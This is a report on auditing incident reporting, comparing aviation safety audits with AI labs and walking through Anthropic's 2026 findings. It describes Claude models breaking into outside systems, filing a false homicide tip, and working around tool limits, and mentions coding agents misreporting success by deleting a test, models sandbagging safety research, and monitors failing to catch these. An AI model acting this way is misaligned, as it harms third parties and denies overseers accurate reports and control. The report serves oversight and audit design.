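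GAO called NASA's survey project a "successful proof of concept" but said it would need revisions before anyone restarted it. NASA had spent more than $11 million on it over six years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*. In January 2007, NASA handed the online version to the largest US pilots' union, which did not plan to run the survey permanently as designed.

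### Observing normal flights

In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits behind the pilots on ordinary flights and records what happens, including mistakes the pilots don't notice and so couldn't report in an interview. Researchers at the University of Texas, led by the psychologist Robert Helmreich, developed the method with airlines in the 1990s.

A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) produces no findings against individual crews. Management and the pilots' union sponsor it together, and any crew may refuse an observer. A high refusal rate is a warning sign that pilots don't trust the airline. Observers, many of them pilots at the same airline, leave names and anything else that would identify the flight off their forms. The forms go to a trusted party, often outside the airline, and managers see only combined results.

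Observers write an account of the flight and code three kinds of event. A threat is a difficulty from outside the crew, such as bad weather. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from the airline's procedures or the crew's own intentions. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or setting that reduces safety.

The observer would code the controllers' late descent clearance on the captain's fast approach as a threat and the crew's failure to slow down in time as an error. Being 25 knots too fast at 800 feet would be the undesired state. She would also note whether the first officer spoke up and whether the crew went around, which is more than flight data or a one-line report would show.

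Afterward, airline and union representatives check the coding against the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded an error because a pilot omitted a callout that the airline does not require, the representatives delete it.

### What observers see

*On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) reported an average of two threats and two errors per flight. More than half of the errors were violations, meaning crews knowingly departed from procedures, but only 2% of these had consequences such as an undesired state. Errors from a lack of skill or knowledge made up 5% of the total, but 69% of them had consequences. An airline that counted errors without looking at their results would therefore focus on violations rather than the errors more likely to have consequences. Harmless violations can still become habits, as the skipped control checks at Bedford did.

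*Threat and error management* (Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich, 1999) describes early audits at three airlines in which crews did not respond to about half of their errors. These were either errors that nobody in the crew noticed or errors that somebody noticed and let pass, and an observer can't always tell the two apart. The share that crews missed must be lower than half, but a voluntary reporting system would probably receive reports of few errors of either kind.

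Repeated audits can show whether an airline is improving. Continental Airlines held audits in 1996 and 2000, and approaches that broke the airline's stability criteria fell by 70% between them, according to ICAO's manual on the method. Continental had trained its pilots in managing errors between the two audits, but there was no comparison airline, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

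### Reports, surveys and observers compared

| Method | Does it give a rate per flight? | Does it catch events the crew did not notice? | How does asking or watching change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | No, because the share of events reported is unknown | Rarely | Pilots may stay silent from fear or because they see no point in reporting |
| Random survey | Yes, if the sample is representative and memories are accurate | No | Anonymity reduces fear, but pilots forget, round and interpret questions differently |
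| Cockpit observation | Yes, for the kinds of flight observed | Yes, if the observer notices them | Crews may fly more carefully |

Voluntary reports covered only about a tenth of recorded events at the European airline in the Cranfield study. A survey can pick up some of the missing events, because a pilot who would never bother to file a report may still say how many events he had when an interviewer asks. But if he didn't notice that he landed too fast, he will neither report the event nor mention it in the survey.

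Cockpit observation may bias results more than surveys do, because an observer's presence can change how a crew flies. The crews in Helmreich's count committed violations in front of an observer, so they were evidently not on their best behavior throughout. They may have considered the shortcuts normal or trusted the promise of confidentiality. Crews probably take even more shortcuts when nobody is watching, and those with the most to hide can refuse the observer.

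An airline with flight data can measure part of the effect that observers have on crews. If its software finds unstable approaches on 3% of ordinary flights but only 1% of observed flights, and the routes and weather were similar, observers are seeing about a third of the usual number. The gatekeeper could mark which flights had observers before the airline removes identifying details from the data. The airline has no such check for events that leave no recording, such as a first officer's silence. An AI lab that relied on human observers because its logs were incomplete would have the same problem.

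### When observers see nothing

Observing flights is expensive, so an audit may cover only a few hundred. Rare events can easily be missing from such a small sample. When observers see none, the 3/n rule, applied earlier to the close encounters near Washington, gives an estimate of how common the events could still be.

To see where the rule comes from, suppose an event happens on a share p of all flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

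(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose observers at the invented airline watch 300 flights and never see a crew take off without clearance. The upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The airline makes 126,000 flights a year, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to about 1,260 such takeoffs a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000 flights, observers would have to watch 30,000 flights without seeing a takeoff without clearance. One observer watching four flights a day would need 7,500 days.

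The bound also assumes that observers catch every event. If they notice only 60% of them, it rises to 3/(0.6 × 300), or 1.7%.

Repeated flights with the same crews weaken the result further. If the 300 flights came from 75 crews who flew four each, and the problem is a habit that a crew either has or doesn't, the observers have checked only 75 cases. Up to 3/75, or 4%, of crews could have the habit.

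A survey covers far more flights for the money than cockpit observation does. NASA's 7,000 interviews a year, with an average of 38 flights each, covered about 266,000 flights at roughly $2.20 to $2.60 per flight. If no pilot recalled an event, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.1 per 100,000 flights, or 1.8 if pilots remembered only 63% of such events. But if pilots don't notice an event, a survey can't measure how often it happens, and 300 observed flights would be better evidence.

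## Anthropic's 2026 review of unintended model actions

An AI lab that keeps its models' transcripts can search them months later for events that nobody noticed at the time, so it doesn't have to depend on memory or observers. Anthropic did this in 2026, and between July and October it published three sets of findings about what its Claude models had done during tests and in the company's own work.

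### The searches that came first

In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organization's systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the review was meant to cover the evaluations that Anthropic believed had involved internet access, but missed a separate batch. A wider search, which The Next Web puts at 481 million transcripts, found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

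The July review went wrong before anyone read a transcript, because the list of 141,000 transcripts to search left out the one from the January incident. Even a perfect search of that list would have missed the incident. An airline would make the same mistake if it left five aircraft off its list of those with flight recorders.

The totals also make poor denominators. Claude did not become 2,500 times safer between July and September, even though the rate fell from about one in 47,000 (three incidents in 141,000 transcripts) to about one in 120 million (four in 481 million runs). Most of the 481 million runs presumably gave the model no chance to reach anyone else's computer. A useful rate would count only the runs where it had that chance, just as an airline counts unstable approaches per landing.

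At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read 481 million of them. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the searching, and what it finds depends on what people have told it to look for.

### What the October report covers

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder behavior than the break-ins. It sorts the cases into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that was restricted or required payment, and getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

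*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic found these cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. This does not establish whether a person or a program first identified each one. Anthropic's risk report lists staff, outside users, automated review, security monitoring and checks on proposed code changes, and an auditor would want to know which of these found each case. A same-day alert from a monitor would show that the incident process worked, while a case found by a search two months later would be one that everyday monitoring had missed.

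The number of cases is also unclear. Anthropic presents them as examples and refers to the cases it has identified "to date". Neither Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) nor The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives a total. The examples show what can go wrong, but an auditor can't tell from them how many sensitive forms Claude submitted.

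### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The best-documented case began with an automated test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to the passages of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields blank.

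Most of the dates below come from the police statement, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and by The Straits Times. The police got the discovery date from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
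| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators. They did not explain why it was marked as spam.

So an independent record of the event, accurate to the minute, existed all along. It could confirm Anthropic's account but could hardly have revealed the problem, because anyone reading it would have assumed the tip came from an anonymous witness. Air traffic controllers can report a pilot who stays silent because they know which aircraft they are watching, whereas the police had no way to know they were dealing with a model.

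### Whether the model broke a rule

Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting anything "destructive". They did not bar it from submitting forms. An auditor who compared the run with the instructions would have to decide whether a false homicide tip counts as "destructive". If she decided it didn't, she would have no deviation to record, because the gap was in the instructions, as it was at National Airlines.

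Fortune describes another case in which the model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". The model seems not to have followed an instruction, though the case falls in the same category as the tip. Rewriting the instructions could close the gap in the Philadelphia case, but better instructions won't help much if the model doesn't follow the ones it has.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The tip doesn't fit this explanation very well, since nothing seems to have stood in the model's way. Anthropic thinks Claude was "producing example content for the task" in that case and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis.

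The police objected that an AI system had presented made-up information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. They were less concerned with the model's purpose. Both accounts can be true, because a detective who received the tip would have been misled whether or not the model intended it.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems right for this one. But the impact was small because the police website had marked the tip as spam, which Anthropic did not control. On the FAA's grid of severity and likelihood, a process that types invented statements into randomly chosen forms would deserve a worse rating than its first known result suggests.

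### The two-month delay

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also said that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that its systems don't affect city systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police, so detection accounts for almost 90% of the delay.

The transcript existed from the first night, like the unread recordings at Bedford. Under the FAA's sample plan, an airline would check even late-collected flight data within about a month, and Anthropic took more than twice as long. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because flight software already has limits to check against. If nobody at Anthropic had thought to look for false statements on web forms, processing the transcripts sooner would not have helped. The company had already searched 481 million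 transcripts and reported the results on 9 September, but that search apparently did not find the tip, perhaps because it was meant to find break-ins.

The nine days are easier to judge. Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police date the notification to 7 October and the meeting to 8 October, so the company may have sent a short notice first and the details a day later.

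Anthropic didn't need a full explanation before warning the police about the false anonymous tip its software sent at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, though it was reasonable to check the facts first. It presumably didn't know that the tip was in a spam folder, and for all it knew, a detective was following it up. Whatever the law on reporting AI incidents requires, a lab could send the affected party a brief warning on the day it discovers an incident and the analysis later.

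The police then had only two days before the matter became public. When Anthropic contacted them, it said it would publish its report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic shut down the automated test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, the police said. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough.

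Cutting off internet access is probably the strongest of these measures. It works regardless of what the model intends or the monitors miss, and an engineer can check it by trying to connect. But it is temporary and covers only evaluations. Some of the October cases came from staff using Claude for their own work, such as one researcher's statistics project, and many of those tasks need the internet.

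Anthropic also built tooling that blocked all of the described cases when the company tested it on them. The test is worth doing, but it is weak if the engineers knew the cases while they were building the tool. Similarly, a flight data rule written after the Bedford crash would certainly flag the Bedford jet. Better evidence would come from testing the tool on cases the engineers had never seen and counting how many harmless actions it blocks.

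Another question is who decides that the monitoring is reliable. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, who works at the AI oversight lab Transluce and used to head the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. Transluce has an interest in saying so because its business is examining AI systems, but Anthropic did run the search, choose the categories, rate the severity and pick the examples itself. It withheld the names of the organizations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In the Philadelphia case, outsiders can at least compare two accounts, because the police issued their own.

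### Transcripts compared with flight recordings

Anthropic found the tip only because of the transcript, so the transcript is the obvious candidate for the role of flight data at an airline. The two kinds of record differ, however, in ways that matter to an auditor.

| | Flight data used for monitoring | Model transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What produces it | Sensors and a recorder | Software logs the model's actions and their results; the model writes the rest |
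| What it omits | The crew's reasons and conversation | What happens afterward outside the test, and possibly the real reasons for an action |
| How long it lasts | Under the FAA's sample plan, crews' identities go after about seven business days | At least six months or so in one case at Anthropic |
| Who may read it | Analysts, but only the gatekeeper can link it to a crew | Whoever the lab allows |
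| Whether software can test a limit | Yes, for measurements such as speed and height | Yes, for some actions, but not for whether a statement is true |

A model writes much of its own transcript, including its reasoning and its final summary of what it did, so those parts are closer to a self-report than to a flight recording, which the pilot does not write. The log of the commands the model ran and their results is an independent record, provided that the model can't alter it.

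The two parts can contradict each other, so an auditor can do a small cross-check within a single file. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. A reviewer who read only the summaries would have missed all of these roughly 170 cases. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rate at a large lab could be quite different.

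Transcripts also leave out facts that a reader needs. The Philadelphia transcript could show that Claude had submitted the form, but not what happened to the tip. In the earlier break-ins, the instructions described a simulation, so an attack on a real company could look the same in the transcript as an attack on a dummy target. A reader who trusted the instructions would make the same mistake as the model and would need the network's records to correct it.

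A lab can change a few words in a transcript and run the model again from that point. In September, Anthropic reported doing this with one of the break-ins, adding stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and took offensive actions anyway, so the false instructions can't be the whole explanation for what it did. An airline can put other crews in a simulator, but it can't return the same captain to 800 feet with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt.

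A lab can look back only as far as its saved transcripts go. The January break-in came to light only after the July review, so Anthropic must have kept that transcript for at least about six months, though this doesn't establish a general policy. If the company had deleted test transcripts after 60 days, it would not have found the Philadelphia tip, and the police would probably never have learned where it came from.

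Access to transcripts should be easier to arrange than at an airline, at least for automated tests, because no employee was directing the model and so no gatekeeper is needed. Anthropic published the transcript that it had edited and rerun so that others could study it. Transcripts of staff using Claude are more like flight data because they show what an employee asked for, and an employee who expects blame for a careless request may prefer to work where nothing is logged. Customers' conversations raise separate privacy problems. A transcript that contains a working attack on a server is not safe to share freely, whoever was using the model.

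### Limits that software can test

Some limits on a model's actions are as easy to check as airspeed. Software can detect whether a model submitted a form or connected to the internet during a supposedly sealed test. A ban on submitting forms would have caught the Philadelphia tip without anyone judging whether it was true, but it would also flag harmless forms such as search boxes. Other limits require judgment, such as when Anthropic's classifier has to distinguish a model aggressively probing its test environment from one just exploring it.

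Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations to check whether models had broken out of their sealed environments. In the evaluations that used its own containment tools, it found no model that had broken through to outside systems, although models had made use of some faulty settings. This is reassuring about break-outs, but a clean result means only that the monitors found nothing of the kind they were designed to detect. It would not cover the Philadelphia test, in which Anthropic had given Claude access to the internet.

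Monitors can also miss the behavior they are meant to detect. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on safety research without saying so. Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this. In one training run described in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), penalizing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less, but the results did not show that it took fewer.

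Even a good monitor can leave a lab with many flagged runs to check. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 10 million runs contain a serious unwanted action, and that its monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless runs. It will flag about 10,090 runs, fewer than 1% of which contain a serious unwanted action. At five minutes per run, one person working full time would need about 21 weeks to check them all. The other ten bad runs would be among the almost 10 million that the monitor did not flag. If an auditor read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, she could conclude from the 3/n rule only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is bad, although the true rate is about one in a million.

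## Which parts of an aviation audit transfer to AI labs

In the Philadelphia case, at Bedford and near Washington, the evidence existed before anyone acted on it, but an auditor who read only the incident file would have missed most of it. The most useful practice a lab can take from aviation is probably comparing that file with records that don't depend on anyone choosing to report.

The main difference is that a lab's record is harder to read than an airline's, because deciding what counts as an incident at a lab often takes judgment. Labs also work under very few written standards, while airlines work under hundreds. But a lab can save nearly everything its models do and rerun a session.

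How much of an aviation audit transfers therefore depends on the lab's logs. In the table, "full logs" means that the lab records every model action and its result, keeps the records long enough to search them, and prevents the model from altering them. "Partial logs" means that the lab does this for only some of its activity. An employee running a model on a laptop, or a customer running a downloaded model on private servers, may leave no usable log.

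| Element | Aviation practice | Lab with full logs | Lab with partial logs | Activity with no usable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Part 5, the IOSA standards and the airline's own manuals | Transfers once the lab writes down what counts as an incident and who must act | Transfers, but the lab must also list what it does not log | Transfers, with a rule on which work may go unlogged |
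| Independent evaluator | Staff who do not run the function under review | Transfers fully | Transfers fully | Transfers, but the evaluator has less to examine |
| Protected reporting | ASAP and just culture | Needed mainly for explanations | Needed for explanations and to find unlogged events | The main source of information |
| Cross-check | Matching pilots' reports with flight data | Matching the incident register with flagged and randomly chosen sessions | Works only for the logged part | Impossible; surveys, observation and planted events are partial substitutes |
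| Follow-up of findings | A finding stays open until someone verifies the fix | Transfers, and the lab can rerun old sessions to test the fix | Reruns are possible only for saved sessions | Repeating a planted event can test some fixes |
| Outside audit | IOSA and national regulators | Feasible if auditors get secure access to the logs | Feasible, but the auditor must state what she could not check | Mostly limited to procedures and interviews |

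Independent evaluation is the easiest element to copy because it depends on reporting lines rather than data. A lab could immediately stop its head of incident response from appraising the job performance of the people who review the incident process.

Partial logs are the easiest to misread. If a lab logs four-fifths of its sessions, an auditor can't assume the rest are similar, because sessions often go unlogged for a reason, such as a sensitive project or a new tool that nobody has connected to the logging system yet. The auditor should start by listing everything the lab's models do and marking which activities are logged. Anthropic's July review missed a break-in because the review's list was incomplete.

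### Rules an auditor could test against

For AI incidents, an auditor could now test against two state laws, a European code and the lab's own published framework.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to describe, among other things, how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". The law defines four kinds:

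- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

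The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits none of these, and the four break-ins that Anthropic found don't seem to either. A lab could have hundreds of similar events and nothing to report. The thresholds may be sensible for alerting a state government, but they are a poor way to define incidents for an audit, because most incidents do little harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

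When a lab has to report an incident, California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The lab doesn't have to state the cause, how it fixed the problem or how it discovered the incident.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident and the same four items. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it, so New York's wording gives an auditor slightly more to test. A new state office may also demand more information after an incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's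 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for much more. A report on a serious incident covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). Companies must also monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a report should include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. An auditor can check all of this, as well as the notification deadlines, which range from 24 hours to 15 days across the three sets of rules. But the code is optional, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act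 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The lab's own framework may be the most useful standard to audit against. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the framework serves much like an airline's manual. But this also rewards vague promises, which are hard to break. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) includes "serious incident reporting with defined timelines based on incident severity". An auditor could check that the timelines exist and that staff meet them, but this would not show how many incidents never reached the people responsible for reporting them.

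### How the AI rules compare with IOSA

IOSA gives auditors more than 900 provisions and fixed steps for checking them, while the two state laws mostly list topics. The laws leave the content to the company and give an auditor no steps to follow.

SB 53's provision on internal disclosures is an exception. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers or violations anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. An auditor could pull ten disclosures and look for the monthly updates, much as she would check an airline's replies to pilots' reports.

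An IOSA-style standard for the rest of the process might read, "The lab shall compare its incident register with a random sample of logged sessions every quarter." The auditor would get the full list of session types, confirm that the lab drew its sample at random, reread 50 sessions and check that any incidents in them appear in the register. Neither state law requires anything like this.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's AI safety law requires an outside audit. A draft of SB 53 analyzed by the California State Assembly would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030. New York also dropped third-party audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

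California may tighten its AI safety rules. In August 2026, OpenAI called for the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

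### A proposal for internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that labs set up an audit office that reports to the board. It would work at three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What the model can do, and whether safeguards block harmful outputs | Test methods and results, technical details of the safeguards, and sometimes the model's weights |
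| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Procedures, incident records, staff interviews and system logs |
| Governance | Who decides, how staff escalate problems and what the board oversees | Organization charts, board minutes and interviews |

An incident process belongs mainly to the system level, but escalation belongs to the governance level. An audit of only one level could miss a case in which the monitors worked but a manager ignored them, as FAA managers ignored the controllers' warnings about Route 4.

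The proposal's sample plan gives incident response 80 days, which is generous given that IOSA's minimum for an entire airline is 30 auditor days. The auditors would read the response policy and the team's instructions, review incident logs and exercise results, interview responders, and examine how the company would contain a model or restore an earlier version. If the company withholds operational records, the auditors can judge only the process as documented. If it withholds technical evidence, they should say they can offer only limited assurance.

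This would be a good audit of how a lab handles the incidents it knows about. But the plan does not list sessions that the monitors failed to flag, so it could not produce anything like a reporting rate.

The proposal's sample finding has a similar gap. In it, a lab deletes conversation data under its normal retention rules before investigators can use it, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days. That would help investigators, but an auditor looking for missed incidents also needs the unflagged sessions. Ninety days would also have been too short for the January break-in, which Anthropic found at least six months later. A lab that can't afford to keep everything could keep a random sample of unflagged sessions for a year.

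Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. In-house auditors can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but others may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Outside specialists may still see very little. When METR, which tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than on the underlying evidence.

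### Four levels of outside assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits by independent outsiders at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access most relevant to incidents | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model, company statements and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
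| AAL-2 | Months | Information on past incidents, samples of training and testing logs, escalation records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

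In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 audit is not much use for reviewing incident processes. It could establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but the auditor would see little of how staff handle incidents. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which she could compare past incidents with logs, but a company that chooses its own sample can leave out the worst sessions. Brundage and colleagues mention random sampling of logs as a safeguard for the highest levels. It would make sense to require it at AAL-2 as well, since drawing a random sample takes little effort.

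The paper also recommends that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. That would give a lab a reason to cooperate, whereas leaving the missing part out of the audit would reward the refusal. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. That is a reason to check the cost estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, but it doesn't make the distinction between the levels less useful.

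### A worked audit

A hypothetical lab logged 40,000 sessions last quarter, each covering one task or conversation. Its monitoring software flagged 120 of them. The auditor has reviewers read all 120 using the lab's written definition of an incident, and they confirm 60. She then looks for those 60 in the incident register, where staff are supposed to enter every incident, and finds nine. The register contains 15% of the confirmed incidents, close to the 10.75% reporting rate at the European airline.

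That covers only the sessions the software flagged. To look for incidents it missed, the auditor draws 600 of the other 39,880 sessions at random. The reviewers find no incidents, but by the 3/n rule up to 0.5% of the unflagged sessions could still contain one:

3/600 × 39,880 ≈ 200

If each session contains at most one incident, the lab had between 60 and about 260 incidents, and the register holds between 3.5% and 15% of them. The software could therefore have missed most of the incidents even though the sample was clean. To lower the upper bound on missed incidents to 20, the reviewers would have to read about 6,000 unflagged sessions, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

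A better choice of sessions would save most of that work. Suppose the auditor is mainly worried about harm to outsiders, and only 4,000 of the unflagged sessions gave the model live internet access. If she draws all 600 from those and finds nothing, the bound is 3/600 × 4,000, or 20. This works only if the other sessions had no access, so she should check the network settings rather than the test instructions, which were wrong in the first Anthropic break-ins.

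Reviewers can miss incidents too. To test them, the auditor could mix the 60 confirmed incidents into the random sample and use reviewers who haven't seen those incidents before. If they catch 48, or 80%, the bound for the whole lab rises from 200 to about 250. It might need to rise further, because incidents that software can find are probably also easier for people to spot.

The register can provide another estimate. If it also contains five incidents from logged sessions that the software did not flag, then with the nine that match flagged sessions it has 14 in total. The formula used earlier for pilots' reports and flight data gives 60 × 14 / 9, or about 93 incidents. Like the airline estimates, this is probably too low, but it is a plausible figure to use alongside the upper bound.

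The auditor still has to explain why 51 confirmed incidents are missing from the register. The alert history might show that staff opened 33 of the alerts and closed them without making an entry, and never opened the other 18. The unopened alerts would suggest that the lab has too few people or too many false alarms. She would need to interview staff about the other 33, because they may have misunderstood the definition of an incident, thought an entry was pointless or wanted to avoid trouble for a colleague. She can record all 51 as a nonconformance if the lab's procedure requires an entry for every incident, but otherwise only as a concern.

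Six months later, the auditor checks the corrections. New entries in the register would show that staff report more, but not that the models cause fewer incidents. The lab can test its technical fixes by rerunning the 60 sessions, and variations the engineers have not seen, in a sealed environment. The auditor should also draw a new random sample, because a lab that expects her to reread the old one has an incentive to fix only the problems it contained.

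### Activity that leaves no usable log

None of these calculations covers sessions outside the logs. The simplest fix is often to start logging those sessions. Adding a recorder to an old aircraft requires parts and mechanics, while a lab can often add logging by changing its software. If privacy or cost rules out logging everything, the lab could log a random 5% of sessions and tell staff that it does so. The lab will still be unable to log some activity, such as what customers do with downloaded models.

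A staff survey is the cheapest substitute. The auditor could ask 300 randomly chosen employees how many times in the past two weeks a model took an action outside the task they gave it, with examples of what counts. The short period and the examples should avoid some of the problems of NASA's pilot survey. However, someone who leaves an AI agent running overnight may notice little of what it does. Anonymity is also harder to provide than it was for thousands of pilots, because a detailed answer from someone on a team of six can reveal who gave it.

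Observers can catch some of what employees miss. An observer might spend a day beside an engineer and note which permissions the engineer gives a model, which warnings the engineer dismisses and whether anyone checks the result. As in a cockpit, people may be more careful when someone is watching. One observer also can't follow ten agents working at once, so an observer would learn more about how staff supervise models than about what the models do.

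The auditor can also plant harmless events and count how many of them staff report. For example, she could have an agent submit a form to a dummy website that the lab owns, or leave a file showing that an agent used a password it should not have had. This is the only one of the three methods in which she knows the true number of events. If staff report seven of 20, the detection rate is 35%, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%.

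If staff also reported 14 real events in the same period, dividing 14 by 0.35 suggests about 40 real events in total. The range for the detection rate puts that total anywhere from about 24 to 91. Even this estimate assumes real events are as noticeable as planted ones, but an auditor will naturally plant events she has already thought of. Staff may also come to dismiss real incidents as tests. The dummy website has to be sealed off properly, since the Philadelphia tip came from a test.

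Planted events are probably the best of the three for checking whether people report what they see, but surveys are better for finding problems the auditor hadn't imagined. The auditor can also compare the register with complaints from users and other outsiders, as North Macedonia's inspectors do with reports from air traffic control. This doesn't require a log, but outsiders must have a way to complain, and Wei and Heim note that some developers lack one.

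### Models change faster than aircraft

An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but in 2025 Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a two-year registration like IOSA's would span six or seven releases. An audit of what a model can do may be out of date before the lab has responded to the findings.

A lab's incident process changes more slowly than its models. A new model does not by itself change who reads the alerts, how long the lab keeps its logs or whether the head of incident response supervises the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues count incident response among the slower-moving parts of a company, which they would examine once or twice a year. They would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously with automated tools and hold extra reviews after events such as new releases and serious incidents.

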